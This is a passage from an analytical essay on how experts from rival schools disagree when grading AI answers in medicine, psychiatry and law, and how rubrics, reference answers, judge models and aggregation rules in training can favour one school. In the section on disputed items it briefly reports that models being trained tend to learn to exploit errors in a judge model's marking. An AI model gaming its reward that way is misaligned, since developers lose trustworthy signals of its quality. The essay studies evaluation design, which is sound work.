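The finding about missing information is also modest, since the classification explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Evaluative wording in the criteria also raised disagreement, but it explained only about 1.2% of the variation. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed about their questions, although specialties are poor stand-ins for schools because two cardiologists can differ about how far to trust a mechanism. Nearly all the disagreement remains unexplained. Schools could account for some of it, but the lack of an explanation isn't evidence that they do.

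### Three psychiatrists, three outlooks

The most direct evidence for schools comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction, and collected 360 replies from four AI models. Three certified psychiatrists marked every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and "boundaries" (how clearly the reply explains the limits of an AI and when to seek professional help). The psychiatrists had practised together for 90 minutes beforehand and did not know which model had written which reply.

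The psychiatrists' agreement was poor on every quality. The ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which is worse than chance. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies on suicide, where their marks were on average 0.60 points from the mean mark, than about replies on attention deficit disorder, where the average was 0.46. This difference was small but statistically significant.

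The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist after the marking and found three outlooks. Expert A looked first for anything that might hurt the user and was fairly content with a reply that avoided harm. Expert B cared most about whether the user would keep talking and go on to seek help, and so counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI cannot see. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error, and that an average of the three marks doesn't represent any expert's judgment.

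The interviews make a split by school plausible, but the ratings support it less well than the paper suggests. On boundaries, Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while Expert A's marks were spread over 3, 4 and 5. A difference in strictness is enough to produce the negative alpha, which the researchers take to mean that when one psychiatrist marked high, the others systematically marked low. If one grader gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, they never rank two replies in opposite orders, but their marks on the same reply always differ. Two marks drawn at random from the whole pile differ only about half the time, so the observed disagreement is about twice the expected disagreement, and α ≈ 1 − 2 = −1.

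Expert C's marks were close to this extreme. The paper notes that when A gave a reply a 4 for boundaries, C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so A's mark hardly helps predict C's.

Even so, Experts A and C each had a reason that would probably lead them to the same mark on another day. C gave high marks only when the reply reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. A was satisfied if the reply did not pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. They also read the rubric differently. Its description of a 4 includes a "clear role statement", which C insisted on and A was willing to infer.

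Expert C was the strictest of the three graders on boundaries but the most lenient on harm. C's average marks for the severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78, were the highest of the three. The rubric gives a 5 to replies with no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least danger. Jafari and colleagues read these marks as a sign that C saw the most danger, which would fit a generally demanding outlook. C's mix of strictness and leniency is an interaction between grader and criterion, the sort of pattern that a school would produce, although it fits badly with the paper's own account of C.

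The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it cannot show that anyone else shares them. The label "engagement-centered", for example, refers only to Expert B. The three also differed in years of practice, in the patients they saw and probably in how they felt about AI offering mental health support at all, which the researchers acknowledge as an influence on the marks. Their training does not divide them neatly, since all three listed cognitive behavioural therapy among their methods. Ten more psychiatrists with Expert C's priorities might have agreed with C about the same replies, or disagreed with C as much as Expert A did.

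The researchers also interviewed the experts after the marking and analysed the interviews to explain the numbers. People can easily give reasons for what they have already done, so the interviews may not show why the experts marked as they did. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts in future studies state their clinical framework before marking, which would remove much of this doubt.

### Two lawyers reading the same facts

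The closest legal study examines what experts regard as a reason, though in court cases rather than AI answers. The European Court of Human Rights publishes a statement of facts with each judgment. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) gave two human rights lawyers these statements without the court's reasoning. The lawyers predicted whether the court would find a violation of each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant had invoked, and highlighted the facts that made a violation more or less likely. The resulting dataset, RAVE, covers 40 cases and 76 case-article pairs.

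The researchers compared the two lawyers' highlighting word by word. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56, with only 13 of the 76 pairs above 0.4. One lawyer highlighted an average of 485 words, and the other 373. Word-by-word comparison is a strict test, since two people can choose the same event but end their highlights at different words. Even so, a developer training a model to cite the facts that matter would get a rather different model from each lawyer's highlights.

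Together with the lawyers, Xu and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of possible causes. Some lie in the material:

- The law may allow several readings.
- The court's staff may have written a confusing or repetitive account of the facts.
- The task may leave out information that the lawyers need.

Other causes of disagreement come from the annotators, who may be careless, hold personal views, or change their minds over time, sometimes because the case law has changed. Disagreement between schools would fall under personal views if one sees a school as a fact about lawyers, or under the law's openness to several readings if one sees it as a fact about law.

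The researchers then looked for signs of each cause and compared the average kappa with and without it. Missing information had the strongest effect. The court's database often omits an applicant's subsidiary complaints. Kappa averaged 0.09 on the omitted complaints, which the researchers had to recover by hand, and 0.28 on the others. It was also lower for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, at 0.15 against 0.26. That article has many parts, and the lawyers did not know which of them the applicant had invoked.

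Contrary to what the researchers expected of legal uncertainty, the two lawyers agreed more where the court's own judges had split, with an average kappa of 0.34 against 0.22. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law on those points may have settled by the time the lawyers read the cases. Agreement was no different in cases that the court had designated as especially significant, another sign of uncertainty.

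As in HealthBench, the experts in RAVE disagreed more when they lacked information, but not when the subject was, by the researchers' measure, truly open. This is a reason for caution about reading a low kappa as a clash of philosophies. RAVE could not have found rival schools in any case, because it had only two annotators and they were especially likely to share a method. Both were co-authors of the paper, and both had worked or trained at the court whose cases they were reading.

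*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), a more recent study of the same court, is about disagreement between lawyers and software rather than among lawyers. It tested two techniques that pick out the passages on which a prediction model relied. One lawyer extracted passages from ten cases by hand. A second lawyer then judged 30 sets of passages, ten from the first lawyer and ten from each technique, deciding whether they supported finding a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. One technique failed both tests in nine cases out of ten, and the other in seven, because the techniques often returned scraps of sentences such as "stated that, based".

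The paper does give two figures for agreement among lawyers, from a training phase in which several of them judged whether each machine-selected passage supported the outcome. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for one technique and 0.53 for the other. Both are much better than RAVE's figures, but the lawyers had already revised their guidelines together over twelve trial decisions. They also rejected more than 90% of the passages, and lawyers of different schools could agree that a fragment of text doesn't support an outcome.

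### Fifty-one lawyers marking AI work

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited far more graders for *JudgmentBench*. Fifty-one practising lawyers marked AI-written work on 30 tasks of the kind large American law firms handle, such as drafting questions for jurors or explaining a merger agreement to a client. The lawyers scored some of the work with a rubric written by legal experts, and for other tasks they chose the better of two pieces. The dataset contains 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

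The researchers built the quality differences themselves so they had a standard to measure the marks against. They told a model to write excellent, good or intermediate work, varying six features together, including depth, precision, completeness and willingness to take a position. They then pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task and checked whether the pooled ranking matched the intended one. The rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

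Lawyers agreed less often than the high figure for comparisons suggests. Individual comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores, where 50% is chance. The high figure comes from pooling about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels on each task. If 17 people are each right two times in three, the majority will usually be right. Yang and colleagues found that each lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases. About a third of the judgments therefore went against the majority, and the study doesn't establish whether the dissenters formed a camp.

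Some of the lawyers' apparent agreement about quality may be agreement about length, because the better work was nearly always longer. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers repeated 300 comparisons after the researchers had replaced the weaker piece with a new version longer than the excellent one. They chose the excellent piece 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. This isn't necessarily a bias, since longer legal work may be better because it covers more.

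When two lawyers happened to mark the same piece, their rubric scores agreed moderately, with a reliability of 0.442, but only 206 items overlapped. Only three comparisons overlapped, too few to use. Overlaps were limited because the researchers had generated 50 versions of each piece, so most lawyers saw different texts.

*JudgmentBench* is good evidence that the way of collecting marks affects the result, but almost no evidence on whether graders split by school, mainly because of the work the lawyers were marking. All six features of quality rose and fell together, so no piece was strong by one school's standards and weak by another's. The tasks also leave out constitutional law, where the rivalry between originalists and living constitutionalists is sharpest. A textualist and a purposivist can agree entirely about a checklist for a share offering. The researchers recorded the lawyers'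 experience and fields of practice, but these would not reveal who is a textualist.

None of these studies covers history. Historians' published disputes, such as the one between Browning and Goldhagen over the policemen's testimony, show that a scholar's method can determine how they treat a source. But those disputes are between famous opponents defending their own books, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary historians would split by method if they graded the same AI answers independently.

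### An experiment that would settle it

Testing whether experts split by school or by chance requires a simple experiment with many graders from each school, a record of each grader's school made before grading starts, and some answers that each grader marks twice. American statutory interpretation would be a good first subject because its schools have names and many lawyers know which they prefer.

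The researchers might recruit 20 textualist and 20 purposivist lawyers. A questionnaire would not be enough to sort them, because judges who call themselves textualists often reason from purpose. They could also give each lawyer a few short problems, like the truck in the park, and record which arguments the lawyer found decisive. They would assign the groups on that basis and not change them afterward. A third group of lawyers with no clear preference would be useful too, since many practitioners describe themselves that way.

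All the graders would mark the same 60 answers: four answers to each of 15 legal questions. For each question, one pair of answers would argue from the text and the other pair from purpose. In each pair, one answer would be sound and the other would contain an error that any lawyer should penalise, such as a misquoted statute. Lawyers from each school, not among the graders, would first confirm that the sound answers are good examples of their method. Three further precautions follow from the studies above and from the welded truck:

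- Every grader gets the full facts and the full statute, because missing information causes disagreement by itself.
- The answers to a question are about equally long.
- They all reach the same result, so that a grader who likes the result cannot be rewarding it in disguise.

After several weeks, each grader would mark 12 of the answers again. The researchers would adjust for strictness and then calculate how often two marks on the same answer match. Three causes of disagreement would leave different traces (again, the figures are invented):

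| Main cause of disagreement | Same grader, weeks apart | Two graders from one school | Two graders from rival schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 90% | 85% | 60% |
| Personal habits | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance | 62% | 60% | 60% |

In HealthBench, RAVE and the psychiatrist study, no grader marked the same answer twice. The psychiatrist study also had only one person for each outlook, so there was no way to compare graders within a school.

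The same table could be written as a model with one more layer than the one for HealthBench:

mark = average + answer + grader + (school × answer) + (grader × answer) + error.

A school effect would appear in the school × answer term. If the schools differ only in interpretive method, that term should be large when graders compare a textual argument with a purposive one and close to zero when they penalise a misquoted statute. If the schools also disagree about the misquotation, they probably differ in something other than method, perhaps carefulness or training.

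The number of graders matters as much as the number of answers. A simple test is to shuffle the school labels among the graders and see how often a random division produces as wide a gap as the real one. With three graders in each of two schools, there are only ten ways to divide them into equal groups, so even a perfect split would turn up by chance one time in ten. With four in each school there are 35 ways, just enough for a perfect split to meet the usual standard of one in twenty. Twenty in each school would let researchers detect a partial split, which is the result to expect because real judges' reasoning is mixed.

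The same design can be used in other fields with different answers to grade. Physicians could grade assessments of a drug whose trial results conflict with what its mechanism predicts, using only the evidence available before the decisive trial. Historians could first state what rule they apply to a perpetrator's uncorroborated explanation of his motives, then grade accounts of a massacre that differ in whether they accept such an explanation.

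The time required is not a strong objection, at least in law. If 40 lawyers each marked 60 answers and then marked 12 of them again, they would produce 2,880 marks. A rubric score took a median of 4.73 minutes in *JudgmentBench*, and at that rate the work would take about 227 hours. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study spent about 242 hours.

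## Where in training does one school's method get chosen?

A developer who trains a model with rubrics must decide which questions to use, where the reference answers come from, whom to hire, how to write the criteria, what to do about disputed items and which judge model to run. Each decision can favor one school even if nobody has schools in mind. Researchers have measured such effects mainly in a therapy chatbot before and after training, and in how judge models read rules. Elsewhere, the effect is inferred from how the systems work.

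### Choosing the questions

Rubrics work best on questions with clear answers, so developers tend to look for those. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models judge legal answers in Chinese. It gives priority to tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as reciting statutes, predicting sentences and drafting indictments, and requires a reference answer for every question. This makes answers easier to check, but a lawyer's method matters most where the answer is unclear. A developer following the same policy would probably leave out the memorial truck in the park, or include it with one answer marked correct. A model trained on questions chosen this way would get little practice at weighing text against purpose, though this is an inference, since *LEGALREWARDBENCH* is a test and not a training run.

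A question can also describe the problem in one school's terms. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model to act as a therapist for patients played by another model. Each patient's profile lists core beliefs, automatic thoughts and coping strategies, which are concepts from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). One patient, for example, is stuck on a website he is building and feels worthless unless other people approve of his work. A CBT therapist who looks for a harmful belief has an advantage over a follower of Carl Rogers, who would let the patient lead, because the profile already contains such a belief.

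The researchers used simulated patients because practising on real ones would raise problems of consent and safety. They started with 106 profiles and used software to expand them to 13,093. They judged the quality of the new profiles partly by whether CBT terms were used correctly.

### Reference answers

In Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model wrote the criteria for each question from a reference answer. One example question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer applies a formula, 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, then recommends about 150 as a cautious start. The rubric makes both the formula and the dose of about 150 "essential".

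Suppose a physician answers that the hospital should treat the cause of the acidosis first and withhold bicarbonate unless trials show that it helps such patients. That answer would fail both essential criteria and an "important" one about showing the calculation. Under the paper's fixed weights, it would lose at least 2.7 of the 5.3 available points, however good the argument. The physician may be wrong, but the answer would lose those points only because it differs from the reference answer.

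Developers have a good reason to use reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 35.9% on HealthBench after training with rubrics written from reference answers, 32.0% with rubrics written without them, and 34.8% with rubrics written by physicians. Reference answers therefore measurably affect what a model learns, but the experiment did not compare answers from rival schools.

In law, the reference answer is often a court's decision. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, trained a small model on 51 legal cases and tested it on 41. In one case, RGIS Inventory Specialists argued that West Virginia's tax exemption for "electronic data processing services" covered its work counting stock for shops with its own equipment and software. The rubric gives one point for identifying that the court ruled against the company and another for explaining that the "true object" of the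 service was counting stock, not processing data. A lawyer who reached the court's result from the statutory definition alone would lose the second point, and one who sided with the company would lose both.

After training, the model's accuracy rose from 71.79% to 79.49%, above the 76.92% of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The gain is about three cases, since these percentages match 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39, although the test set had 41 cases. Scale wanted a model to predict who wins, so the court's own reasoning was the right standard. But if Scale had used *King v. Burwell*, a rubric made this way would have required Roberts's argument about the insurance markets and penalized the reasoning in Scalia's dissent. A model trained on a court's decisions would probably learn the majority's method, though Scale's experiment did not test for this.

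An answer key can also affect how a judge model treats later questions. Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026) gave a language model wrong answers alongside correct solutions and had it list the errors, about 250 for each field (*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*). A judge model then checked new answers against the list and rejected any that contained a listed error. This helped the judge spot wrong answers in coding, mathematics and chemical engineering. In law, an answer key based on textualist rulings could put "argues from the law's consequences" on the list, and the judge would then reject every later answer that argued this way.

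LEGALREWARDBENCH offers more evidence that reference answers matter. Judge models picked the preferred answer more often when they could see the reference, and GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 88.7%. Huang, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to legal questions having more determinate answers than most open-ended tasks. But they had chosen tasks with clear criteria, and annotators had written the rubrics from the same reference answers. Some improvement is to be expected when judges can see the reference answers behind the labels.

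### Experts and criteria

Developers like to work with experts who understand what they want. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 39 legal experts for *PLAWBENCH*, a Chinese legal test, and chose the 17 whose work best matched their requirements and "logical frameworks" to lead the checking. This helped keep 850 questions consistent, and it may mainly have screened out careless work. But a competent expert with a different idea of legal logic would also have matched less well.

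Shi and colleagues then based their scoring on one account of legal reasoning, an adapted syllogism in which the lawyer states the law, states the facts, reasons from one to the other and draws a conclusion. In the harder cases, an answer earns credit for reasoning only if its steps come in the correct order. Top models' reasoning scores fell by 6 to 8% under this constraint, and the researchers attribute the drop to fragile logic. Some of it might come from answers that argue soundly in another order. A purposivist, for example, may compare the consequences of two readings before deciding what the statute means. PLAWBENCH is only a test so far, but its designers plan to use it in training.

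Criteria can also favor purposivism. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) describe how experts at the data company Surge AI restate what the user wants and why before writing rubrics for everyday and office tasks. In one example, a user summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help with their Spanish. A literal rubric would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary, so reading for intent is clearly better here. But a model that learns to look past the wording of a request might do the same with a statute, and textualists would object to that. The paper did not test whether this happens.

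Some software makes a split in method visible at this stage. *Rubrics as Rewards* worked from one reference answer per question, whereas the system in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) draws its criteria from several models' answers. In one mathematical example, it recorded that two of four answers used proof by induction and two used direct computation, so a developer who sees the record at least knows there is a choice to make.

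### Disputed items

When experts disagree about a criterion, designers usually try to remove the disagreement before training starts. If a judge model marks erratically, the model being trained learns little from the reward. Mehta and colleagues add that models tend to learn to exploit such errors during training. In their project, a senior reviewer settles disputes between rubric authors, who reword each criterion until the judge model's verdict matches their own. The rewording is often harmless, as when one judge model counted "his heart" as alliteration until the author specified the poetic kind. But if a textualist and a purposivist disagree about a criterion, the reviewer's ruling puts one method into the rubric and leaves no record of the other. *RAR^2* (2026) instead drops criteria that appear unreliable.

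Clearer wording can also change what a rule requires. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to reword rules so that twelve ways of reading them would lead to the same verdict. One rule required a chatbot's answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The reworded version prohibited answers that "promote or condone" them. Disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the seven human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning. But a neutral history of the slave trade could break the original rule while satisfying the new one.

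LEGALREWARDBENCH removes disagreement by dropping examples. For most tasks, a language model scored the answers against a rubric, and the researchers paired a high-scoring answer with a clearly worse one. They kept a pair only if a human annotator confirmed the model's ranking. This catches many mistakes by the scoring model, but it would also remove a pair if the annotator rejected the ranking because they reasoned by another method. In a blind recheck of 5% of the final 1,331 pairs, annotators agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at about 65%, on analysis tasks such as weighing evidence, where method probably matters most.

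TherapyGym instead left two skills out of its reward, which was based on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. The scale gives therapists up to six points for each of 11 skills. Two CBT-trained practitioners, both co-authors, studied the scale's training videos together and then rated conversations independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.23 for "guided discovery" and 0.35 for the use of CBT techniques. The researchers dropped both skills to make the reward more reliable and easier to learn from. Guided discovery means helping patients reach their own conclusions, so it is perhaps the skill on the list closest to Rogers's approach.

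Chance may have affected which skills were kept, since the two practitioners had rated only 23 conversations in common. The alpha for setting an agenda was 0.46, with a margin of error of about 0.31.

The trained chatbot also improved at the two skills that earned no points. Its judge-model score rose from 0.11 to 0.75 out of 1 for guided discovery, and from 0.07 to 0.63 for CBT techniques. The model apparently learned related skills together, which is reassuring for a developer who drops a few unreliable criteria within one school. The result is weaker evidence about disputes between schools, because both raters were trained in CBT. If the disputed criterion is the only one that rewards a rival method, dropping it leaves no related criteria from which the model could learn that method.

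### How the judge model reads a rule

The judge model still has to interpret whatever criteria remain. He and colleagues had five open-weight models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules, adapted from principles that the AI company Anthropic had published for its model Claude. Each model judged compliance once without guidance, once when told to read the rule broadly and once when told to read it narrowly. They liken the broad reading to purposivism and the narrow one to textualism. Where the two readings led to opposite verdicts, they checked which one the unguided verdict matched. All five models leaned toward the broad reading on average, although most leaned narrow on a few rules, such as one against toxicity and racism.

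The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ p log₂ p.

Here p is the share of the five models that gave a particular verdict. D is 0 if all five verdicts match, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, the five verdicts were split in more than half of the conversations.

He and colleagues then took the five most disputed rules and told all the models to use the same interpretive strategy, trying twelve strategies in turn. Disagreement was at or near its highest when they named no strategy. Naming one usually reduced disagreement, though for some rules only a few of the twelve did.

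A rubric that doesn't specify an interpretive strategy leaves the choice to the judge model, which may favor one by default. Naming a strategy makes the choice visible and the scores more consistent, but the developer still has to pick the strategy. Consistency is a poor guide to that choice because two opposed strategies can both reduce disagreement.

The judge models' lean toward broad readings does not prove that they are purposivists, because textualism can also produce broad readings. In *Bostock*, Gorsuch read the law broadly on textualist grounds. In the park example, the purposivist reads the ban on vehicles more narrowly than the textualist and lets the memorial truck in. The study also used everyday conversations instead of legal cases, and newer or larger models may lean differently. It did not train a model on the five judges' verdicts, so the claim that such a model would pick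 up the lean is an inference.

### What the therapy reward taught

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues did measure what their reward taught. For each conversation, the reward adds up the scores for the nine remaining skills and subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour, such as failing to respond to a crisis:

R = (s₁ + … + s₉) / 6 − 0.1 × (number of safety problems).

Each s is a score from 0 to 6. The two CBT practitioners rated conversations from before and after training without knowing which were which. The average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 out of 1, and the score for setting an agenda rose from 0.04 to 0.48. The untrained model mostly offered general reassurance. After training, it more often picked out automatic thoughts and proposed next steps. The average rate of safety problems fell from 0.38 to 0.20. Other judge models gave different scores but also rated the trained version higher.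 The main training run cost about $700, so giving a small model one school's habits is cheap.

The researchers chose the school deliberately here. They instructed the model to act as a CBT therapist, and CBT supervisors widely use the scale to assess practitioners. A fidelity scale measures how well a therapist delivers a particular treatment, so it is the right reward for a product meant to deliver that treatment. The researchers acknowledge the focus on CBT as a limitation and plan to cover other therapies.

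In one check, they had the judge model use the scale to score another school's work, 133 sessions led by human clinicians. The sessions came from AnnoMI, a collection in motivational interviewing, a method that owes much to Rogers. Those that AnnoMI's compilers had labelled high quality averaged 0.41 and the low-quality ones averaged 0.13, so the scale captures some skills that the schools share. But across the nine skills in the reward, the high-quality sessions averaged about 0.42, while the trained chatbot scored 0.59 with the same judge. The gap was small for interpersonal skill (0.69 against 0.78) and much larger for setting an agenda (0.16 against 0.42).

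A developer who took these scores at face value would prefer the chatbot to clinicians who had done good work by another method. Some of the gap may come from differences in patients or session length, and a higher score does not show that patients get better. To isolate the school's effect, researchers would need to train the same model with a different school's rubric and compare the two versions. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues compared several training methods, but they have not tested a reward from a general judge that doesn't use the CBT scale.

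## What happens when rival experts' marks are combined?

Both of TherapyGym's human raters had trained in cognitive behavioural therapy, so their marks represented a single school. A developer who wants to avoid that can recruit experts from several schools, but then needs an aggregation rule to combine their marks into one score. The same marks can produce different winners under different rules.

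### Ten lawyers and one truck

Suppose ten lawyers mark three answers to the question about the memorial truck in the park. Answer T argues only from the meaning of "vehicle", answer P argues only from the purpose of the rule, and answer M mixes the two. Six of the lawyers are textualists and four are purposivists (the figures are invented):

| | T | P | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mark from each of the six textualists** | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
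| **Mark from each of the four purposivists** | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| **Mean** | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| **Lowest mark** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

T's mean is (6 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.68. M has the highest mean, although it is nobody's first choice. M also wins under maximin, a rule that picks the answer whose lowest mark is highest.

T wins a majority vote because six of the ten lawyers prefer it to both P and M. T also wins under the Borda count, in which each lawyer gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. T gets 12 points, M gets 10 and P gets 8.

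The mean is sensitive to small changes in the panel. If s is the share of textualists, T's mean is 0.2 + 0.8s, which exceeds M's 0.70 when s is above 62.5%. Replacing one purposivist with a seventh textualist would therefore make T win. The mean also assumes that a 0.7 from one school is worth the same as a 0.7 from the other. If the textualists marked M at 0.6 instead, M's mean would fall to 0.64 and T would win, so they could change the result by exaggerating their objections to M. Under maximin, a single careless grader can make any answer lose by giving it a low mark.

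Even when the compromise wins, training can favor one school over the other. GRPO is a training method that compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If these three answers form one group, M is 0.83 standard deviations above the average, T is 0.58 above and P is 1.41 below. Training would then make the purely textualist answer more likely and the purely purposivist one less likely.

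M may be better than T or P if it sets out both arguments and explains which one prevails, but it is worse if it mentions both and never chooses between them. An average can't distinguish these cases, so it can't show whether M deserves to win. The three psychiatrists' averaged marks had a similar problem, since they represented no psychiatrist's own judgment.

Some test designers use the median to limit the influence of one unusually strict or lenient judge. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of how AI models conduct legal consultations, takes the median score of three judge models and compares it with the mean on 168,383 scores. On the two parts of the test that call for the most case-specific professional judgment, using the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by more than 0.05.

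The median is a good defence against an erratic judge, but it also discounts a judge from a minority school. If two textualists and a purposivist mark answer P, their marks are 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0. The mean is 0.47 and the median is 0.2, so the purposivist's mark has no effect on the median. *DLawBench* switches to the mean when one judge is excluded because it comes from the same company as the model under test. In the park example, excluding one of the textualists would raise P's score from 0.2 to 0.6.

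### What a reward model learns from comparisons

Many developers don't ask experts for marks. They show them two answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the choices. The usual method assumes that each answer a has a single quality score u(a), and that an expert prefers a to b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Training fits scores to the experts' choices. The formula treats disagreement as random error around one shared scale of quality, which poorly describes how textualists and purposivists disagree.

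Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this method learns when the experts differ in ways that the reward model cannot observe, which they call "hidden context". A lawyer's school is hidden context if the data record only the question, the two answers and the choice. They proved that a reward model with unlimited data, if it can give any answer any score, ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the share of experts who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. T's average is 0.6, M's is (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5 and P's is 0.4, so T comes first.

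Siththaranjan and colleagues contrast this with least-squares regression on numerical marks, which learns the mean. So ten lawyers with fixed opinions would train a reward model to prefer T if the developer asked them for comparisons, and M if it asked for marks. Developers may choose between comparisons and marks for practical reasons. In *JudgmentBench*, for example, comparisons recovered the intended order of quality far better than rubric scores did.

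*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys this result and later work on it. Their proof shows why the Borda count appears. Training adjusts an answer's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives, equals its actual average win rate. An answer with a higher average win rate therefore always gets a higher score.

An answer's average win rate depends on the alternatives, so adding a bad answer can change the winner. Suppose the developer adds a clumsy version of P. Everyone ranks it below M and P, but the purposivists still prefer it to T. T's average stays at 0.6, because six of the ten lawyers prefer it to each alternative. M's average rises to (0.4 + 0.6 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.67, because all ten prefer it to the clumsy answer. M now comes first, although most of the lawyers still prefer T to M. *Open Problems in Differentiable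 Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head.

Near-copies of an answer can also change the winner. If the developer adds three paraphrases of T to those four answers, and the lawyers have no clear preference among the versions, T's average is 0.55 and M's is 0.53, so T leads again. Language models often produce paraphrases, so a school's success may depend partly on how many versions of its argument the model happened to write. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. The developer must then decide how to measure similarity, and a measure based on wording might count a textualist and a purposivist opinion as near-copies because both discuss the same truck.

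Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers replace the experts' votes with the majority's choice before training, so a 6–4 split is treated the same as a 10–0 vote. The reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, instead of by Borda count. Under this rule T wins with or without the clumsy answer, and the minority's preferences affect a result only when they change which answer gets the majority.

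Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. If ten lawyers split 5–5 between T and P, they may all think the two answers are equally good and have picked at random, or they may belong to two camps that reject each other's reasoning. One comparison from each lawyer can't distinguish these situations. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons from each person can be enough, under certain conditions, to identify the types of voter in a population. A developer who records which expert made which choice would therefore keep valuable evidence about schools with almost no extra work.

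Two further results weaken the Borda count's guarantee. In a real reward model, the answers' scores can't be set independently, because the same parameters produce all of them. Mathematicians have constructed cases in which every expert prefers one answer but the reward model gives the other a higher score, though these cases do not show how often this happens in practice. Experts can also gain by misreporting. In the original set of three answers, the purposivists could pretend to prefer M to P. M's average would then rise to 0.7 and beat T's, giving the purposivists an answer they privately mark at 0.7 instead of one they mark at 0.2.

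### Majorities for the reasons but not for the verdict

A process reward combines marks on separate steps, and the combined result can contradict itself. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem, known as the doctrinal paradox, in courts with several judges. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) gives a standard version. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

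| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Judge 2** | No | Yes | No |
| **Judge 3** | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reason for liability has the support of two of the three judges, but two of the three reject liability. The majority's positions are therefore inconsistent, even though each judge's own positions are consistent.

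Suppose a developer uses these judges to train a model, and an answer earns one point for each claim that a majority accepts:

| What the answer claims | Points for reasons | Point for verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, broken, so liable | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Not valid, though broken, so not liable | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Valid, not broken, so not liable | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Valid, broken, but not liable | 2 | 1 | 3 |

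If the developer rewards only the reasons, the first answer scores highest among the coherent ones, but two of the three judges reject its verdict. If the developer rewards only the verdict, the second and third answers do well, but two of the three judges reject the reason each gives. Adding all the points together is worst, because it favors an answer that contradicts itself. A criterion that checks whether the verdict follows from the reasons would catch the contradiction but leave the three coherent answers tied.

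Rival schools can easily produce this pattern, as with the truck whose moving parts are welded in place. One textualist thinks the truck is still a vehicle and the rule bars every vehicle, so it must stay out. Another agrees about the rule but thinks a truck that can't move is no longer a vehicle. A purposivist grants that people call it a vehicle but denies that the rule bars every vehicle whatever its effects. Two of the three accept "this is a vehicle", two accept "the rule bars every vehicle", and two would let the truck in.

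The gap between experts' approval of each step and their approval of the whole argument can widen as arguments get longer. If ten experts each reject a different step in a ten-step argument, every step has 90% approval, but no expert accepts the whole argument.

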